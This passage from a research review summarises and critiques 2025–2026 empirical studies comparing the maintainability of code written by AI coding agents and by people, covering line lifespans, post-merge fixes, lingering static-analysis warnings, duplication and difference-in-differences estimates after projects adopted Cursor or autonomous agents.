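Estimates of how long code lasts also depend on what counts as the end of a line. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) tracked 32.5 million new lines in 120 TypeScript repositories, without separating human from AI code. The median lifespan was 1.3 years if moving or rewriting a line counts as its end, and 3.0 years if only deletion counts. About a quarter of lines disappeared with their whole file or in a bulk edit, usually because of a decision about a module or feature. The lifespan of those lines is weak evidence of how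 hard they were to change.

Rahman and colleagues also classified the commits that modified the lines. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code. This difference is too small to suggest that agents' lines survive only because their faults take longer to appear. The share of commits classified as testing or security depended heavily on how keywords were matched. Searching commit messages for "auth" to find security work also finds the "Co-authored-by" trailers that agents add. When keywords could match parts of words, testing and security made up 29.7% of the changes to agent code, compared with 3.9% when keywords had to match whole words.

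### Fixes after a merge

Agent code may need more repairs even if developers do not edit it more often overall. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for corrections in the 30 days after a pull request was merged. It collected later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each one corrected the specific change made in the first pull request. Manual checks found that 90% of the fixes the model accepted were genuine.

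Of 2,012 merged agent pull requests, 3.7% needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is modest, and working habits may explain some of it, because a person may push a correction without opening a pull request, which this search would miss. The fixes are also evidence that the code behaved incorrectly rather than that it was hard to change.

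Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes. This seems to contradict Sawada and colleagues' finding that people do most of the maintenance. A likely reason is that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted corrections within a month, when a developer may send the mistake back to the same agent. Sawada and colleagues counted all edits over at least six months, most of which were not bug fixes. They also identified who did the work by the name on each commit, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used the name on the pull request. Codex, which only Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could include, doesn't explain the difference, because the share rises to 79% without it.

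### Issues that remain in the code

Static metrics are another way to follow agent-written code after a merge. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code checkers on the files changed by 302,579 AI-labelled commits in 6,299 repositories, before and after each commit. They counted a warning as an issue introduced by AI if it was new and fell on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 issues, which came from only 9.1% of the commits. Of these issues, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables and error handlers that catch every kind of error.

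They then looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. A commit by Claude left an unused variable in the program Stirling-PDF, and a maintainer removed it the next day. In firecrawl, Devin added a function call that used an undefined variable. The call failed whenever it ran, and it was not fixed for 42 days.

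Older issues were about as likely to remain as newer ones. The share remaining was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers were steadily working through a backlog, a smaller share of the older issues should remain. The pattern is more consistent with most issues disappearing early and the rest staying, although the projects and tools in each age group may differ.

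Developers did not necessarily repair the other 77.3% of issues, because an issue also counts as resolved if somebody deletes or completely rewrites the file. The researchers scanned commits on all branches, so code from a branch that nobody merged could also look resolved. When two of them checked a sample by hand, they found that about 14% of the reported issues were false alarms and about 15% of the survival labels were wrong.

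Liu and colleagues also did not compare agents with people, because they did not think they could find code that was reliably free of AI. The 22.7% therefore does not show whether issues introduced by agents last longer than those introduced by people. The same commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. The difference may come from the counting rule, which required added smells, but not removed ones, to be on changed lines.

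Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, used SonarQube in a similar way on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. About 16% introduced at least one new issue. Cursor's fixes averaged 8.3 issues and Codex's 0.5, but one pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. After dividing by the number of lines changed, they found no significant difference between agents. They did not compare the agents' fixes with human ones either.

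*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri et al., 2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests for reworded duplicates, which text-matching tools miss. The study used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that have similar purposes. A pull request's score is the highest similarity between any function it adds and any function already in the repository. Across 617 pull requests to the agent framework crewAI, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

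This could mean that agents often rewrite code they could have reused, which would help explain why Mao and colleagues found less textual duplication in model-written code. But the score uses only the closest match, so a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances to score highly than one that adds just one. Huang and colleagues do not report adjusting for this, and the result comes from one project.

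### What changed when projects adopted Cursor

Researchers can compare whole projects before and after they adopt an AI tool, instead of labelling individual lines. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) does this for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers found 806 repositories with a Cursor configuration file and dated each project's adoption to the first commit that touched such a file. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors.

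A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute everything that changed in those months to Cursor. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in similar projects that did not adopt it:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If warnings rise from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 120 in the others, the estimated effect is 50 − 20 = 30 warnings. This estimate is correct only if warnings would have changed by the same amount in both groups without Cursor, an assumption known as parallel trends.

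To make that more plausible, He and colleagues matched the adopters with 1,380 repositories that had the same main language and similar activity histories. Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, they fitted a model to all the months when repositories were not using it. The model accounted for each repository's usual level, events that affected every project in a given month, and changes in size and activity. They used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, then averaged the differences between the predictions and what happened.

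In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the method to projects that began accepting pull requests from autonomous agents. They separated projects that had already used an AI code editor from those with no sign of earlier use. In the table, complexity is the total cognitive complexity of the codebase, and an asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

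| Outcome | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| SonarQube warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%* | +7.9%* | −0.9%* |

Cursor increased output only briefly, which the averages don't show. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed higher throughout the six months that He and colleagues tracked.

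He et al. suggest that the accumulated technical debt then slowed development, but their estimates imply that it explains only a small part of the fall in output. They write that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, although the coefficient in their table implies about 39%. At 39%, a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce output by about 22%, far too little to cancel a threefold increase in output. They also think debt alone is insufficient to explain the fall. They consider it highly plausible that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less, but a configuration file does not show how much anyone used the tool.

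Much of the increase in warnings probably comes from having more code. In a second analysis that accounts for how size and quality change together over time, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%.

The two groups developed similarly before adoption, which supports the parallel-trends assumption but can't rule out another cause that coincides with adopting Cursor. For example, a developer about to build a large feature has a good reason to set up a new tool that month. The feature would bring a burst of new lines and a lasting increase in complexity even if the developer wrote it by hand.

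In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than predicted two months before the first pull request from an autonomous agent, so the agents cannot have caused that part of the increase. This group is also small, with 117 adopters and 73 comparison projects. Where agents were the first AI tool, the number of lines added stayed well above the prediction for six months, unlike after Cursor adoption. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests, which excludes those that tried an agent once or twice and stopped.

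### Repeating old work with agents

Coppola, Esposito and colleagues plan to compare agents' fixes with developers' fixes for the same issues, so that the choice of task doesn't affect the comparison. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) is their registered report, which sets out the study's design before there are any results. They will draw on more than 628,000 issues from 450 established open-source projects and use only fixes that developers made before 2021, when human authorship is much safer to assume. For each selected issue, they will restore the code as it was before the fix and have an agent write its own. They plan to test the models GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5.

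Each agent will work on the same issue as the developer, starting from the same code. The researchers will compare the two fixes on 110 maintainability metrics, then test whether technical debt grows faster across releases with the agents' fixes than with the developers'.

The original fixes have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Growth across releases will also be harder to interpret than the single fixes. If agents always start from the developers' code, as the design describes, the comparison would not show whether one agent fix makes the next one harder. The outcomes are again static metrics rather than the effort needed for later changes.
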